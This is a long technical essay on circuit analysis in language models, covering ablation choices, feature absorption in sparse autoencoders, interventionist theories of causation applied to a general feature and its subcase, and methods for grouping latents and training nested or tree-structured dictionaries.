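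Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the score. Suppose the model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Averaging the percentages also gave a substantially higher score for the GPT-2 circuit.

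*Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, found similar sensitivity. It evaluates circuits by replacing activations outside them with those from a corrupted prompt. When it used average activations instead, circuits for a code documentation task scored 0.00 in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, but one in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. The sensitivity seems to increase as the test ablates more edges, which is a problem for small circuits because they leave more edges to ablate.

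The same study provides some evidence of redundancy. On a name task, removing all of a condensed circuit's edges left a median accuracy of 0.52, so the rest of the model could still partly do the task. Only 15% of the circuit's edges mattered individually.

A stricter ablation can be preferable even if it lowers the scores. In early experiments, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that good scores were much easier to get when ablation used activations from other prompts, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying to interpret. The study used average activations instead and also checked that ablating the supposedly relevant parts destroyed performance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven analytic choices together and finds that the resulting circuits aren't functionally interchangeable, so they aren't just different descriptions of the same mechanism.

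Comparisons between methods seem more robust than individual scores. Arora and colleagues still found neurons inside the MLP to be the sparsest units when they replaced averages with zeros. Li and Subramani's main conclusions also held when they switched from zeros to averages.

For finding backups, ablating components together can matter more than the choice of replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked attention heads in GPT-2 small by how likely they were to be backups, using four replacement values: zeros, averages, activations from other prompts and random noise. The paper scored each ranking by how well it separated known backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rankings based on single ablations scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value, while those based on conditional co-ablation scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

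## Whether a general feature and its subcase are two causes

In the tests so far, the general latent and the "short" latent are separate nodes because a researcher can switch off either one, but this doesn't show that the answer S has two causes. Any word that is "short" must start with S, and philosophers disagree about whether two properties can both be causes in one model when one guarantees the other. Their usual example is a decision and the brain state that underlies it. Most of the arguments also apply to circuits, except that a researcher can separate the two latents even though nobody can separate a word from its first letter.

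### What interventionists mean by a cause

Ablation experiments use the same basic idea as interventionist theories of causation, on which X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X would change Y. The philosopher James Woodward gave the best-known version in 2003, and Baumgartner quotes it in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*. On this definition, X is a direct cause of Y within a chosen set of variables if a possible intervention on X changes Y, or the probabilities of its values, while every other variable in the set stays fixed at some value.

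An intervention I on X, with respect to Y, has to meet four conditions:

- I causes X.
- I overrides everything else that normally causes X.
- I affects Y only through X.
- I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route avoiding X.

The last two conditions exclude badly designed experiments. In *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?*, Hoffmann-Kolss (2023) describes testing a painkiller by giving it with a glass of water, when the water alone may cure the headache. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an experimenter looks up the atmospheric pressure and sets a barometer's dial to match, so the dial predicts storms without causing them.

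### Independent fixability

A researcher can apply this definition only if it is possible to change one variable while the others stay fixed. Woodward later made this an explicit requirement, called independent fixability. It must be possible to set the variables, by separate interventions, to any combination of the values each can have on its own. A combination counts as impossible if it contradicts logic, mathematics or a definition, but not if it is merely hard to bring about.

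Let S stand for whether a word starts with the letter S, and W for whether the word is "short". Independent fixability requires all four combinations of yes and no to be possible. Three are easy to find: "short" (S yes, W yes), "shirt" (S yes, W no) and "table" (S no, W no). The fourth would be the word "short" without an S at the start, which is a contradiction. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), by Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock, has a very similar example, in which the impossible combination is saying hello loudly without saying hello.

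With only these two variables, a researcher can still run some tests, such as keeping W at no while changing "shirt" to "table", or keeping S at yes while changing "short" to "shirt". But suppose the model has a variable for every S-word. Fixing all of those variables also fixes S. If S is fixed at yes and every S-word except "short" is fixed at no, the word must be "short". No variable can change alone, so none passes the test for being a direct cause of the answer.

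Whether a variable counts as a cause when its test is impossible depends on how one reads Woodward's definition. Baumgartner's *The Logical Form of Interventionism* distinguishes four readings. On the reading that best fits Woodward's 2003 book, a cause must pass the test, so the claim that the first letter causes the answer is false. On the reading that best fits a 2008 paper by Woodward, the claim has no clear meaning. Both results seem odd when the task is to name the first letter. A third reading makes the claim true, but only because it counts every impossible test as a success. Every variable would then cause itself, since nobody can intervene on a variable with respect to itself.

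### Excluding the pair or making an exception for it

One response is to keep a general feature and its subcase out of the same model. Eronen (2012) bases this on the causal Markov condition, a standard assumption in causal modelling. Under this condition, each variable in a model that includes all the common causes must be independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes.

Suppose 10% of words start with S and 5% of those are "short". No other words are "short", so starting with S and being "short" are strongly correlated, but neither property causes the other. One could add the writer's choice of word as a common cause, which would account for the correlation statistically.

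That would create a different problem, which *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) illustrates with the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. These must add up to 24, so nobody can work an extra hour without giving up an hour of something else. Drawing the person's decision as a common cause of all four would wrongly suggest that each can change separately. Because they can't, we cannot separate the health effects of more work from those of less sleep.

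Eronen's solution is to drop one of the variables, so that the model contains the answer and either the first letter or the word. Yang and Hoffmann-Kolss have also argued that models containing such pairs are problematic. For circuits, Eronen's solution would mean drawing one graph with general features and another with specific ones.

Baumgartner replies that dropping a variable from the model isn't enough, because the fourth condition on interventions covers every other cause of Y, including those outside the model. Changing a word's first letter always changes the word, and the word is another cause of the answer, so no change to the first letter qualifies as an intervention. Restricting the condition to variables inside the model would be worse, because the barometer experiment would then pass whenever the model omitted atmospheric pressure, and the dial would count as a cause of storms.

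Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, defends a version that allows both variables. As Baumgartner reconstructs it, an intervention on X may also change anything related to X by definition or supervenience, and those variables don't have to be held fixed. (One property supervenes on another if it can't change unless the other does, as a word's first letter can't change unless the word does.) A researcher may then test the first letter's effect by changing "short" to "table", even though this changes the word too. Scientists already work this way when they test whether a drug cures a disease, since they don't try to hold the drug's chemistry fixed while varying whether patients take it.

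Baumgartner accepts this practice where one property is nothing over and above the other. Suppose a pigeon pecks at anything red, and someone shows it a scarlet object. We can explain the peck by the object's being red and also by its being scarlet, because being red has its effects through whichever shade is present. The two explanations describe one mechanism at different levels of detail. Red and scarlet therefore aren't overdetermining causes like Suzy's and Billy's rocks, because Baumgartner notes that ordinary overdetermining causes act along independent paths.

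The exception is harder to justify if the higher-level property has causal powers of its own, as some philosophers believe mental properties do. If a decision influenced behaviour separately from the brain state, it would be a second possible cause, and a test that let both vary at once could confuse the two.

Baumgartner also compares two graphs of such a case. Both have an edge from the brain state to a later event in the brain, but only one has an extra edge from the decision to that event. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change the decision while holding the brain state fixed, which supervenience makes impossible. Woodward's amended definition always favours the graph with the extra edge, so the preference can't come from evidence. It is either a substantial metaphysical assumption or a convention about how to draw graphs. A convention of using as few edges as possible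 would favour the other graph.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that Woodward's relaxed conditions are unnecessary because independent interventions on a higher-level property are possible without them.

Baumgartner's account of red and scarlet seems to fit words best. "Starts with S" has no influence on a first-letter task beyond that of the particular words that start with S. This suggests that the general feature and its subcase are one cause described at two levels, but only if the causes are facts about the word rather than latents inside the model.

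### "Starts with S" as a list of words

One can also read "starts with S" as a long disjunction: the word is "short", or "shirt", or "sand", and so on. If causal models had to exclude disjunctions, they would lose most general features. Hoffmann-Kolss argues against excluding all disjunctions but shows that some disjunctive variables make the interventionist definition useless.

In the example, a researcher wants to know whether a person's headache causes an allergic rash, and plans to remove the headache with a painkiller. The person is allergic to apples. Let D be true if the person consumes apples or doesn't take the painkiller. D can affect the rash. If the person has taken the painkiller and consumed no apples, D is false, and drinking apple juice then makes D true and causes the rash.

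D is therefore another cause of the rash, and by definition it is correlated with taking the painkiller. This violates the fourth condition, so giving the painkiller no longer counts as an intervention on the headache. The same argument applies to any other treatment, so it follows that headaches can't cause rashes, whatever the medical facts are.

Ignoring correlations that come purely from logic doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher still has to hold D fixed. Suppose D is true at the start because the person hasn't taken the painkiller. To keep D true after giving the painkiller, the researcher has to make the person eat an apple. The rash then appears, so curing the headache seems to have caused it.

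Hoffmann-Kolss proposes counting a disjunctive variable as a possible confounder only if its alternatives share a causal power that matters for the effect. Apples, apple juice and apple pie can all cause the rash, so "eats apples or apple products" is a sensible variable. Eating an apple and skipping a painkiller share no such power.

By this standard, "starts with S" is a good variable for the first-letter task, since every S-word can lead to the answer S. It is a poor one for predicting the next word of a sentence, where "short" might lead to "term" and "sand" to "castle". A researcher can check a node by swapping in other S-words and seeing whether the node's response stays about the same.

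Under full absorption, the general latent does worse than its label. It fires if the word starts with S and isn't "short", so when it is off, the word either doesn't start with S or is "short". Like D, the off state combines alternatives that have opposite effects on the answer, and one of them is another variable in the model. A researcher who reads the off state as "doesn't start with S" will be wrong about "short", the word that has its own latent.

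### Cholesterol and models with constraints

Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, keep logically related variables in one model and add the relation as a constraint. Their main example is total cholesterol. Leaving aside a third kind, it is the sum of low-density cholesterol (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol (HDL), which protects against it:

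TOT = LDL + HDL.

In a standard causal model, every variable has its own equation, and an intervention replaces that equation with a chosen value. A researcher can therefore set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and total cholesterol to 180, even though LDL and HDL add up to 190.

Setting only the total doesn't work either. If the model computes the total by adding LDL and HDL, setting the total to 200 deletes that equation and leaves LDL at 120 and HDL at 70. The model then describes an impossible patient, whose LDL and HDL don't add up to the total. It also predicts no change in heart disease, because neither kind of cholesterol has changed.

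Beckers and colleagues therefore add a constraint, a set of permitted states. A state counts as a solution only if it satisfies the remaining equations and the constraint. Total cholesterol has no equation of its own, so if a researcher sets LDL to 130 and the patient's diet keeps HDL at 70, the constraint makes the total 200.

Setting the total directly still fails, because diet fixes LDL at 120 and HDL at 70, and no permitted state combines those values with a total of 200. When a model has no solution, every statement about the result is trivially true. Beckers and colleagues show how this can mislead, using a model that includes temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. A vulnerable patient gets heatstroke at 40°C, which is 104°F. If the weather equation still fixes the temperature at 35°C, setting the Fahrenheit variable to 104 leaves the model without a solution, so the statement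 that the patient would be fine is trivially true.

Their remedy is an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation, so that only the constraint limits its value. Disconnecting the Celsius variable makes it 40, and the patient gets heatstroke as expected. For cholesterol, the outcome depends on which variable the researcher disconnects:

| Disconnected when setting the total to 200 | LDL | HDL | Risk of heart disease |
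|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no solution | no solution | undetermined |
| LDL | 130 | 70 | rises |
| HDL | 120 | 80 | falls |
| Both | any two values that add up to 200 | | may rise or fall |

In the last case, the intervention is ambiguous. The instruction "raise total cholesterol to 200" doesn't determine what happens to LDL and HDL, and the effect on the heart depends on that. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) describes how this ambiguity led some trials to find that diets raising total cholesterol increased heart disease and others to find that they reduced it.

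Rubenstein and colleagues also say that a coarse model and a detailed one agree only if every detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention gives the same results at the coarse level. Total cholesterol fails this condition for heart disease. But Dong points out in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that the same intervention can be ambiguous for one effect and well-defined for another, so total cholesterol may still be a suitable cause of other health outcomes.

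The framework allows inequalities as constraints, so it can also represent the "short" example. W is 1 if the word is "short", S is 1 if the word starts with "s", and each is 0 otherwise. The constraint is W ≤ S, and the prompt sets both to 1. Setting S to 0 has no solution while the prompt still fixes W at 1. If the researcher disconnects W from the prompt, W becomes 0 too, so the word disappears along with its first letter. Setting W to 0 is simpler because S can stay at 1, and the word becomes another S-word such as "shirt". If the researcher also disconnects S, the new word may start with any letter, and the intervention is ambiguous.

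Replacing "short" with either "table" or "lamp" sets S to 0. Both replacements make S the wrong answer, so setting S to 0 has a well-defined effect on whether the answer is S. Its effect on which letter the model names is ambiguous, because "table" leads to T and "lamp" leads to L. A statement of the experiment's result therefore needs to include which replacements are allowed.

### Setting a latent and setting a concept

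A latent is a number in a running program, and a researcher can overwrite it with any value. Two latents therefore satisfy independent fixability even when their concepts don't. All four combinations are available, including the one whose labels contradict each other:

| General latent | "Short" latent | What the labels imply | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | The word is "short" | On "short", with clean coding |
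| On | Off | The word is another S-word | On "shirt", with either coding |
| Off | Off | The word doesn't start with S | On "table", with either coding |
| Off | On | A contradiction | On "short", with full absorption, or after an ablation of clean coding |

The pair of values in the last row can mean two different things. Under full absorption, it is the ordinary code for "short": the activation still contains the first letter, and only the labels contradict each other. After an ablation under clean coding, the activation contains the word direction w without the letter direction g, and possibly no text ever produces that activation.

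Two concepts can be logically related without their representations in a model being related in the same way. Every instance of "short" starts with S, but a model could represent the word without representing its first letter, or work out the letter several layers later. In a causal model of the text, an edge from "is the word 'short'" to "starts with S" would be a mistake, just as it would be a mistake to say that saying hello causes someone to say it loudly. But the same edge may be correct in a causal model of the network, because the network may compute the first letter from its representation of the word.

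Whether overwriting a latent is enough to establish causation depends on which interventions one accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two views. One, associated with Judea Pearl, lets an intervention set a variable to a new value in the equations without an explanation of how the change could come about. The stricter view requires that the change at least make sense. For example, one can write an equation in which being a kitten or a lizard determines whether an animal is warm-blooded. One can then change the variable from "lizard" to "kitten", but it isn't clear what it would mean for the same animal to change in this way.

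Ablating a latent also meets the stricter requirement, because the researcher changes the latent's value. Describing the ablation as removing the concept causes a problem, because no one can remove the concept "starts with S" from "short" and keep the word. A researcher can set the general latent to zero, but under full absorption this changes nothing. A researcher can also remove g from the activation, which changes what later layers receive under either coding.

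A causal model predicts the effects of interventions on its variables, but somebody has to decide which actions count as those interventions. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that researchers often leave this decision implicit. In an invented dialogue, Sofia believes that A causes B and asks Omar to intervene on B. His first two results disagree with her prediction, and each time she tells him that he didn't carry out the right intervention. She accepts only his third attempt, which matches. If she always judges attempts by whether they match her prediction, no experiment can prove her wrong.

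A researcher can easily make the same mistake with absorption. Suppose they believe that "starts with S" causes the answer, ablate the general latent on "short" and see no effect. Absorption would explain this, since the ablation would have left the letter information in place. But if they infer absorption only from the failed prediction, no ablation can count against their original belief. Chanin and colleagues avoided this by finding the letter direction with a separate probe, so they could tell whether an ablation removed the letter information before looking at its effect on the answer.

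### Which edges each reading removes

With directions, a researcher can run the test that was impossible in Baumgartner's example: reduce g or w while holding the other fixed, and measure how a later node responds, as in the earlier test for added word paths. The altered activation may be unlike anything the model normally encounters, but this matters less when the change is small. Replacing "short" with "shirt" provides a partial check using ordinary text.

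If the letter and the word are two causes, each gets its own edge when the target responds to them separately. If they are one cause described in two ways, they share a single edge to the target. Unless noted otherwise, the table again assumes that "say S" reads g with weight 2 and w with weight 1.

| Original graph | Two causes | One cause at two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean coding, edges of 2 and 1 into "say S" | Keep both edges | Replace both with one edge of 3 |
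| Full absorption, one edge of 3 from "short" | Split it into 2 from the letter and 1 from the word | Keep one edge of 3 |
| Full absorption, target reads only g, one edge of 2 from "short" | Remove the word's edge and draw it from the letter | Keep one edge of 2 |
| Early latent writes only w, later latent computes g from it | Keep the edge from word to letter | Remove it |
| Early latent writes g + w, later latent reads only g | Remove the edge from word to letter and draw one from letter to letter | Remove it |

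Neither reading justifies deleting the "short" edge because the general feature already covers it. With clean coding, deleting it would leave 2 of the 3 units of input and omit a real effect of the word direction. Merging the edges preserves the total but hides how much comes from the letter.

The fourth row is the strongest reason not to apply the one-cause reading everywhere. The early and later latents represent logically related properties, but the model needs a mechanism to get from one to the other. Removing the edge between them would delete the step that computes the word's spelling.

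The third row resembles the "short" latent in Gemma 2 2B, where only the S component made a significant difference to the answer. The letter was the only cause on that prompt, and it came from a node labelled "short".

The number of causes can therefore differ between targets in the same graph. A node that promotes the answer S may respond only to g, while another that promotes "term" after "short" may respond mostly to w. For the first node, the pair is one cause with a misleading label. A third node that responds to both directions has two causes, even though no text could contain the word without its first letter.

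## Grouping overlapping features and training better dictionaries

Ideally, a graph would give each target one correctly labelled edge for every feature it responds to. Researchers can get closer to this by combining nodes after building a graph, or by building the graph from different units. Combining nodes is much easier, but it only helps when the graph has too many nodes. It can't separate the S direction from a "short" latent that has absorbed it.

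### Adding up the edges in a group

Researchers have mostly formed supernodes by hand, reading each latent's top examples and deciding which latents belong together. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. In 15 human-annotated graphs for Gemma 2 2B, the average graph had about 34 latents in six or seven groups.

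A natural way to draw a group's edge to a target is to add its members' signed edges. The table does this for "short" and for a case where the subcase corrects the general rule. For the second case, suppose a model has to name the first sound of a word. Most words that start with S begin with the same sound as "sand", but "sugar" doesn't, so a "sugar" latent might suppress the answer that the general latent promotes.

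| Case | Edge from general latent | Edge from subcase latent | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Short", clean coding | +2 | +1 | +3 | 3 |
| "Short", half absorption | +1 | +2 | +3 | 3 |
| "Short", full absorption | none | +3 | +3 | 3 |
| "Sugar" corrects the usual sound | +3 | −2 | +1 | 5 |

The reader sees one edge for the group instead of two. For "short", that edge is 3 in every row, regardless of how much absorption there was or how the dictionary divides the credit.

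In the "sugar" row, though, the group adds only 1 to the usual sound, which looks like weak evidence for it. The same group adds 3 on "sand", because the "sugar" latent is off there. From the graph for "sugar" alone, a reader can't tell a weak general rule from a strong rule with an exception. Showing the sum of absolute values (5) next to the signed sum (1) would reveal the difference and take no extra computation.

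Grouping also removes the double counting along a chain. In an earlier example, "short" added 2 to a target directly and 3 through the general latent, and the two latents' influence scores added up to 1.6. If the two latents form a group, the edge between them becomes internal to the group. The group adds 5 to the target and has an influence of 1.

Grouping doesn't fix a real double count. The group's edge still includes the surplus that the error node removes, so the error node has to stay visible. Grouping also can't restore latents already pruned, so a contribution split over several small latents is safe from pruning only if the researcher groups them first.

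### Grouping by inputs and effects

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and mostly keeps opposed features apart. For each feature on each prompt, it calculates how much each input token contributes to the feature's activation and how much the feature adds to the logit of each of the model's top five answers.

To compare two features, they take the cosine similarity of the input lists, a, and of the output lists, c. They set negative values to zero and combine the two:

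similarity = 2ac / (a + c).

This is the harmonic mean, which is zero if either a or c is zero. They average it over the prompts where both features appear in the graph, then use spectral clustering to divide the features into groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups.

Suppose "sugar" and the general S latent both respond to the same token, so a is 1, but their effects on the output are opposed, with a similarity of −0.6. The ordinary average would be 0.2, which would still slightly favor grouping them. The harmonic mean, with negative values set to zero, would be 0. If their effects instead had a similarity of 0.6, the harmonic mean would be 0.75.

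On questions about state capitals, this almost entirely prevented opposed features from sharing a group. The share of feature pairs within groups that had opposite effects on every answer was 0.1% with 16 groups and 0.0% with 64. K-means, a standard clustering method, gave 14.4% and 10.3% on the same lists.

That measure misses partial opposition. If one feature adds 3 to each of two answers and another adds −1 to the first and 3 to the second, their output similarity is still 0.45. With identical inputs, they get a score of 0.62 and could easily be grouped together, although they push the first answer in opposite directions. The groups also weren't sharply separated. Their silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are higher for more distinct groups, were 0.07 and 0.19.

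The groups had sensible effects. When Llama 3.1 8B completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas", it gave Austin a probability of 96.5%. Setting a "Dallas Texas" group to zero lowered Austin to 52.7% and raised Oklahoma to 22.1%. Setting a group that suppresses southern capitals to zero raised Austin to 98.4%. A signed sum over both groups would have hidden that suppression.

The same method found groups that affect whether the model gives dangerous advice about taking pills. The model gave such advice in 28% of its answers to one prompt. Setting a group that responds to the word "pills" to zero raised this to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%.

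These experiments grouped MLP neurons, but the method accepts other units, so one could apply it to the features "short" and "starts with S". It handles duplicates much better than exceptions. It should group the two features when both fire and push towards the same answers, but under full absorption they never fire on the same word. If no prompt's graph contains both, their similarity is zero by definition, and the method can group them only through other features that resemble both.

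### Grouping by labels

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method, in which a language model groups the latents. GPT-5 mini first writes a description of each latent based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. The model then sorts the 50 most influential latents into named groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 latents and 60 cents for one with about 585.

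They compared the pipeline's groups with those in the 15 hand-annotated graphs. Given a group's description, a language model had to pick which of ten latents belonged to the group. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for pipeline groups of a similar size. It did about equally well on both when recognising texts that activate a group (81.8% and 81.7%).

The first comparison probably favors the pipeline, because the test uses language-model descriptions of the latents and the pipeline formed its groups from such descriptions. Human annotators may have grouped latents for other reasons, such as their place in the graph.

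A better test used 100 questions that need an intermediate step, like the one about Dallas, where the model first has to identify Texas. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

Grouping worked poorly on a set of about 200 addition problems. Only 12 of the 1,885 group names described anything like a step in the calculation, and 65% just named tokens in the prompt. The groups still scored 87% on the test of picking one latent out of ten. That test evidently measures whether a group's members resemble one another, which is weak evidence that the group explains the computation.

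The pipeline also ignores the edges between latents, and the latents' layers and token positions. It therefore can't distinguish a graph where "short" activates the general latent from one where both feed "say S" in parallel. It might detect that "sugar" suppresses the usual sound if the relevant token is among those listed, but it doesn't use the sign of the edge in the graph.

The right grouping can also depend on the target node. The instructions tell the language model to use the prompt to judge how broad each group should be. For the Dallas question, it might put the surrounding southern states in one group and Texas in its own. But a graph for "short" could contain one node that depends only on the letter and another that depends mainly on the word. Merging "short" with "starts with S" would suit the first node but mislead readers about the second, so a fixed set of groups for the whole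 graph can't suit both.

### Grouping by responses to other prompts

Probe prompting groups latents by their activations on other prompts rather than by labels alone. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, have a language model write four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, with a similar structure. They record where each latent fires most strongly on each prompt. Fixed rules then classify the latent as detecting a single word, a broader concept or a relationship, or as promoting an output. Latents with the same role and name form a group.

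For the question about Dallas, they compared the result with a graph that people had labelled. In the swap test, they suppressed the groups for another state and amplified those for Texas to see whether the model would answer Austin.

| | Labelled by hand | Probe prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in groups | 21 | 458 |
| Groups | 5 | 8 |
| Completeness score | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Replacement score | 0.30 | 0.53 |
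| Successful swaps | 38 of 49 | 40 of 49 |

The higher completeness and replacement scores are unsurprising, since they count influence that passes through grouped latents and the automatic version groups 22 times as many. Adding 437 latents barely changed the swap results, which suggests that many of them duplicate one another or hardly matter for this task. But the procedure tries stronger amplification when a swap fails, so a small group may make up for missing members. Swaps with random sets of latents, matched for number and layer, never succeeded.

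The human labels existed only for the Dallas graph. The groups for the other 49 states came from probe prompting in both columns, so the comparison tests only half of each swap. Probe prompting succeeded 72.8% of the time over all pairs of states, but only 41.7% of the time on a task about companies' founders and 18.9% on one about painters' first names. Random sets succeeded at most 7.6% of the time on any task.

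These rules would normally give the "short" and "starts with S" latents different roles, because the first fires on one word and the second on many. Probe prompting therefore merges several latents for the same word but leaves the general feature and its subcase as two nodes. It could also expose an exception if one prompt contained "short" and another "shirt", but with only four or five prompts, that would probably happen only by luck or if the researcher already suspected the exception.

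### Tying what a latent reads to what it writes

Repairing an exception requires a dictionary in which the general latent fires on "short". Under full absorption, that latent's encoder direction is g − w, but its decoder direction is g. Tied weights prevent this mismatch by making each latent use the same direction for both.

A tied latent that reads g − w also writes g − w. On every S-word other than "short", it adds an unwanted −w, which another latent then has to cancel. Suppose g and w are at right angles and have length one, and the two latents use the directions

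(g − w)/√2 and (g + w)/√2.

On "short", only the second latent fires, at √2. On other S-words, both latents fire at 1/√2 and their outputs sum to g. The reconstruction is perfect, but the penalty is √2 on every S-word. With the earlier frequencies (5% of examples contain the subcase and 20% contain the general feature alone), the average penalty is 0.35. Clean coding has a lower average penalty of 0.30, so training no longer favors this form of absorption.

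The rotated version has a lower loss if the subcase occurs more than about 0.7 times as often as the general feature occurs alone. Tied weights could therefore still leave an exception in a letter's feature if one word accounts for a very large share of the letter's uses.

In the toy experiment with four directions, tying the weights eliminated absorption and recovered every direction. It also worked with ten directions in a nine-dimensional space, where each pair overlapped by about 10%, although the reconstruction was no longer perfect. The results are encouraging, but language models contain far more directions and much messier hierarchies.

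A bigger obstacle for circuit analysis is that tying weights doesn't suit transcoders. A transcoder's input and output differ, so a latent often has to read one direction and write another. If a layer computes that "short" starts with S, the correct latent reads w, the direction for "short", and writes g, the direction for "starts with S". Tied weights would force the latent to read and write the same direction, so the remedy is only really available for circuits built from SAEs.

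### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, make absorption costly in a different way. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. The smallest uses only the first few latents, and the largest uses all of them. Every one has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so the training loss contains the sum

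Σ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and the sum runs over the chosen sizes.

Suppose the smaller dictionary contains the general S latent and only the larger one adds "short". If "short" absorbs a fraction δ of g, the larger dictionary still reconstructs the word perfectly. The smaller one writes only (1 − δ)g, so its squared error on "short" is 1 + δ². Absorption saves λδ in sparsity penalty but adds δ² in error, and the loss is lowest at

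δ = λ/2.

When λ is 0.1, only 5% of the S direction moves to the "short" latent. An ordinary SAE with the same penalty would move all of it.

This protection works only if one of the dictionary sizes includes one latent but not the other. If both are in the smallest dictionary, every reconstruction uses both, and training favors absorption as much as before. Bussmann and colleagues tried fixed sizes and sizes drawn at random for each batch. Random sizes should separate more pairs because the cutoffs change with each batch.

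The smaller dictionaries also bring back hedging, where a latent takes in part of a subcase that has no latent of its own. In the same example, suppose the general latent fires at 1 on every S-word and "short" makes up a fifth of them. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the loss is lowest when the general latent writes g + 0.11w. With the earlier weights for "say S" (2 on g and 1 on w), the edges on "short" become 2.11 and 0.89 instead of 2 and 1. This distortion is much smaller than that from full absorption, and it moves credit towards the general latent.

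In a toy test with a known hierarchy, the Matryoshka SAE's general latents stayed active when their subcases appeared, unlike an ordinary SAE's. Its latent directions matched the true feature directions with only small overlaps, which fits the calculation above. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 latents active per token, the Matryoshka SAE had a much lower absorption rate than other SAEs but slightly worse reconstruction.

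However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or levels of sparsity. A general latent that fires on every S-word in one run may have no close match in the next, so a circuit that contains it still needs checking against another dictionary.

### Dictionaries with explicit parents

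Cao and colleagues go further with Tree SAE, which assigns general latents as parents to more specific ones during training. A child latent can fire only if its parent does:

final child activation = child activation if the parent is above zero, otherwise 0.

The latents are arranged in layers. Much like in a Matryoshka SAE, the first layer must reconstruct the activation alone, then the first two together, and so on. During training, the method periodically reassigns child latents that have stopped firing to new parents, favouring parents that are active where the reconstruction error is large.

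If "short" is a child of the general S latent, full absorption is impossible because "short" can't fire when the general latent is silent. Partial absorption is still possible because a parent firing at only 0.01 keeps its child on, so the layered reconstruction has to discourage partial absorption.

The design's main weakness for overlapping concepts is probably that each latent has only one parent. The word "short" starts with S, is an adjective and describes size. If the tree puts its latent under adjectives, the rule does nothing to keep the S latent on. Some latents also have no real parent and can fire freely.

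Cao and colleagues tested Tree SAE on GPT-2 small with about 24,000 latents, of which 32 to 80 were active per token. Its absorption was about as low as that of Matryoshka SAEs and clearly lower than that of TopK SAEs. With only about 6,000 latents, it did better than Matryoshka. It also reconstructed the activations better than both alternatives. The matching pursuit SAE, another design meant for hierarchies, had the best reconstruction but more absorption than TopK SAEs, so accurate reconstruction doesn't imply less absorption.

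The parent rule complicates ablation. If a researcher sets the general latent to zero and then recomputes the dictionary's activations, the rule turns off "short" as well. The combined effect of removing both latents then seems to come from the general latent alone, because the dictionary has created a dependence that the model may not have. Holding "short" at its original activation avoids this.

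A non-exhaustive literature search found no tests of Matryoshka or tree-structured dictionaries on circuits. The absorption benchmarks measure whether the general latent fires when it should, but not whether a graph built from these latents better predicts the effects of ablations. Such tests face no obvious technical barrier, since a transcoder can also have nested reconstructions or parent latents. But keeping the general latent on in every subcase wouldn't remove a path that exists in the transcoder and not in the original model.

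### Fewer exceptions, more duplicates

A dictionary that keeps the general latent active on "short" also puts two nodes in the graph where absorption would have left one. Deeper hierarchies add more nodes. If a word belongs to a narrow category inside two broader ones, a dictionary without absorption can have a latent for the word and one for each of the three categories, all active together.

Tree SAE gives a rough idea of how often this happens. In its four-layer version with 80 active latents, the layers have about 56, 11, 7 and 6 active latents per token. Each of the 24 latents below the first layer needs an active parent, unless it has no parent, so a graph could contain up to 24 parent–child pairs per token before pruning. Latents with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so most overlap within the tree should be between general and specific latents rather than between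 siblings.

These pairs add clutter, and when the number of active latents is fixed, the general latent takes a slot that could have gone to another concept. The pairs also make the graph more vulnerable to the pruning problems described earlier, which arise when a contribution is split between latents or when latents correct each other.

Even so, duplicates seem preferable to a missing general latent. A researcher can add edges of 2 and 1 to get 3, but can't recover them from a single edge of 3 without finding g and w some other way. Separate latents also allow separate ablations. Duplicates are visible in the graph, whereas a missing general latent is easy to overlook.

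So it makes sense to train a dictionary with few exceptions, then group its latents before pruning, keeping opposed effects in separate groups. Tree SAE supplies candidate groups because it assigns each child latent a parent. These groups also need checking, since Cao and colleagues found that some of the assigned pairs failed their test for shared meaning.

### Building the graph from neurons

Neuron graphs also avoid absorption by a dictionary, because they use the model's own MLP neurons as nodes instead of training a dictionary. They therefore have no sparsity penalty to encourage exceptions and no dictionary error.

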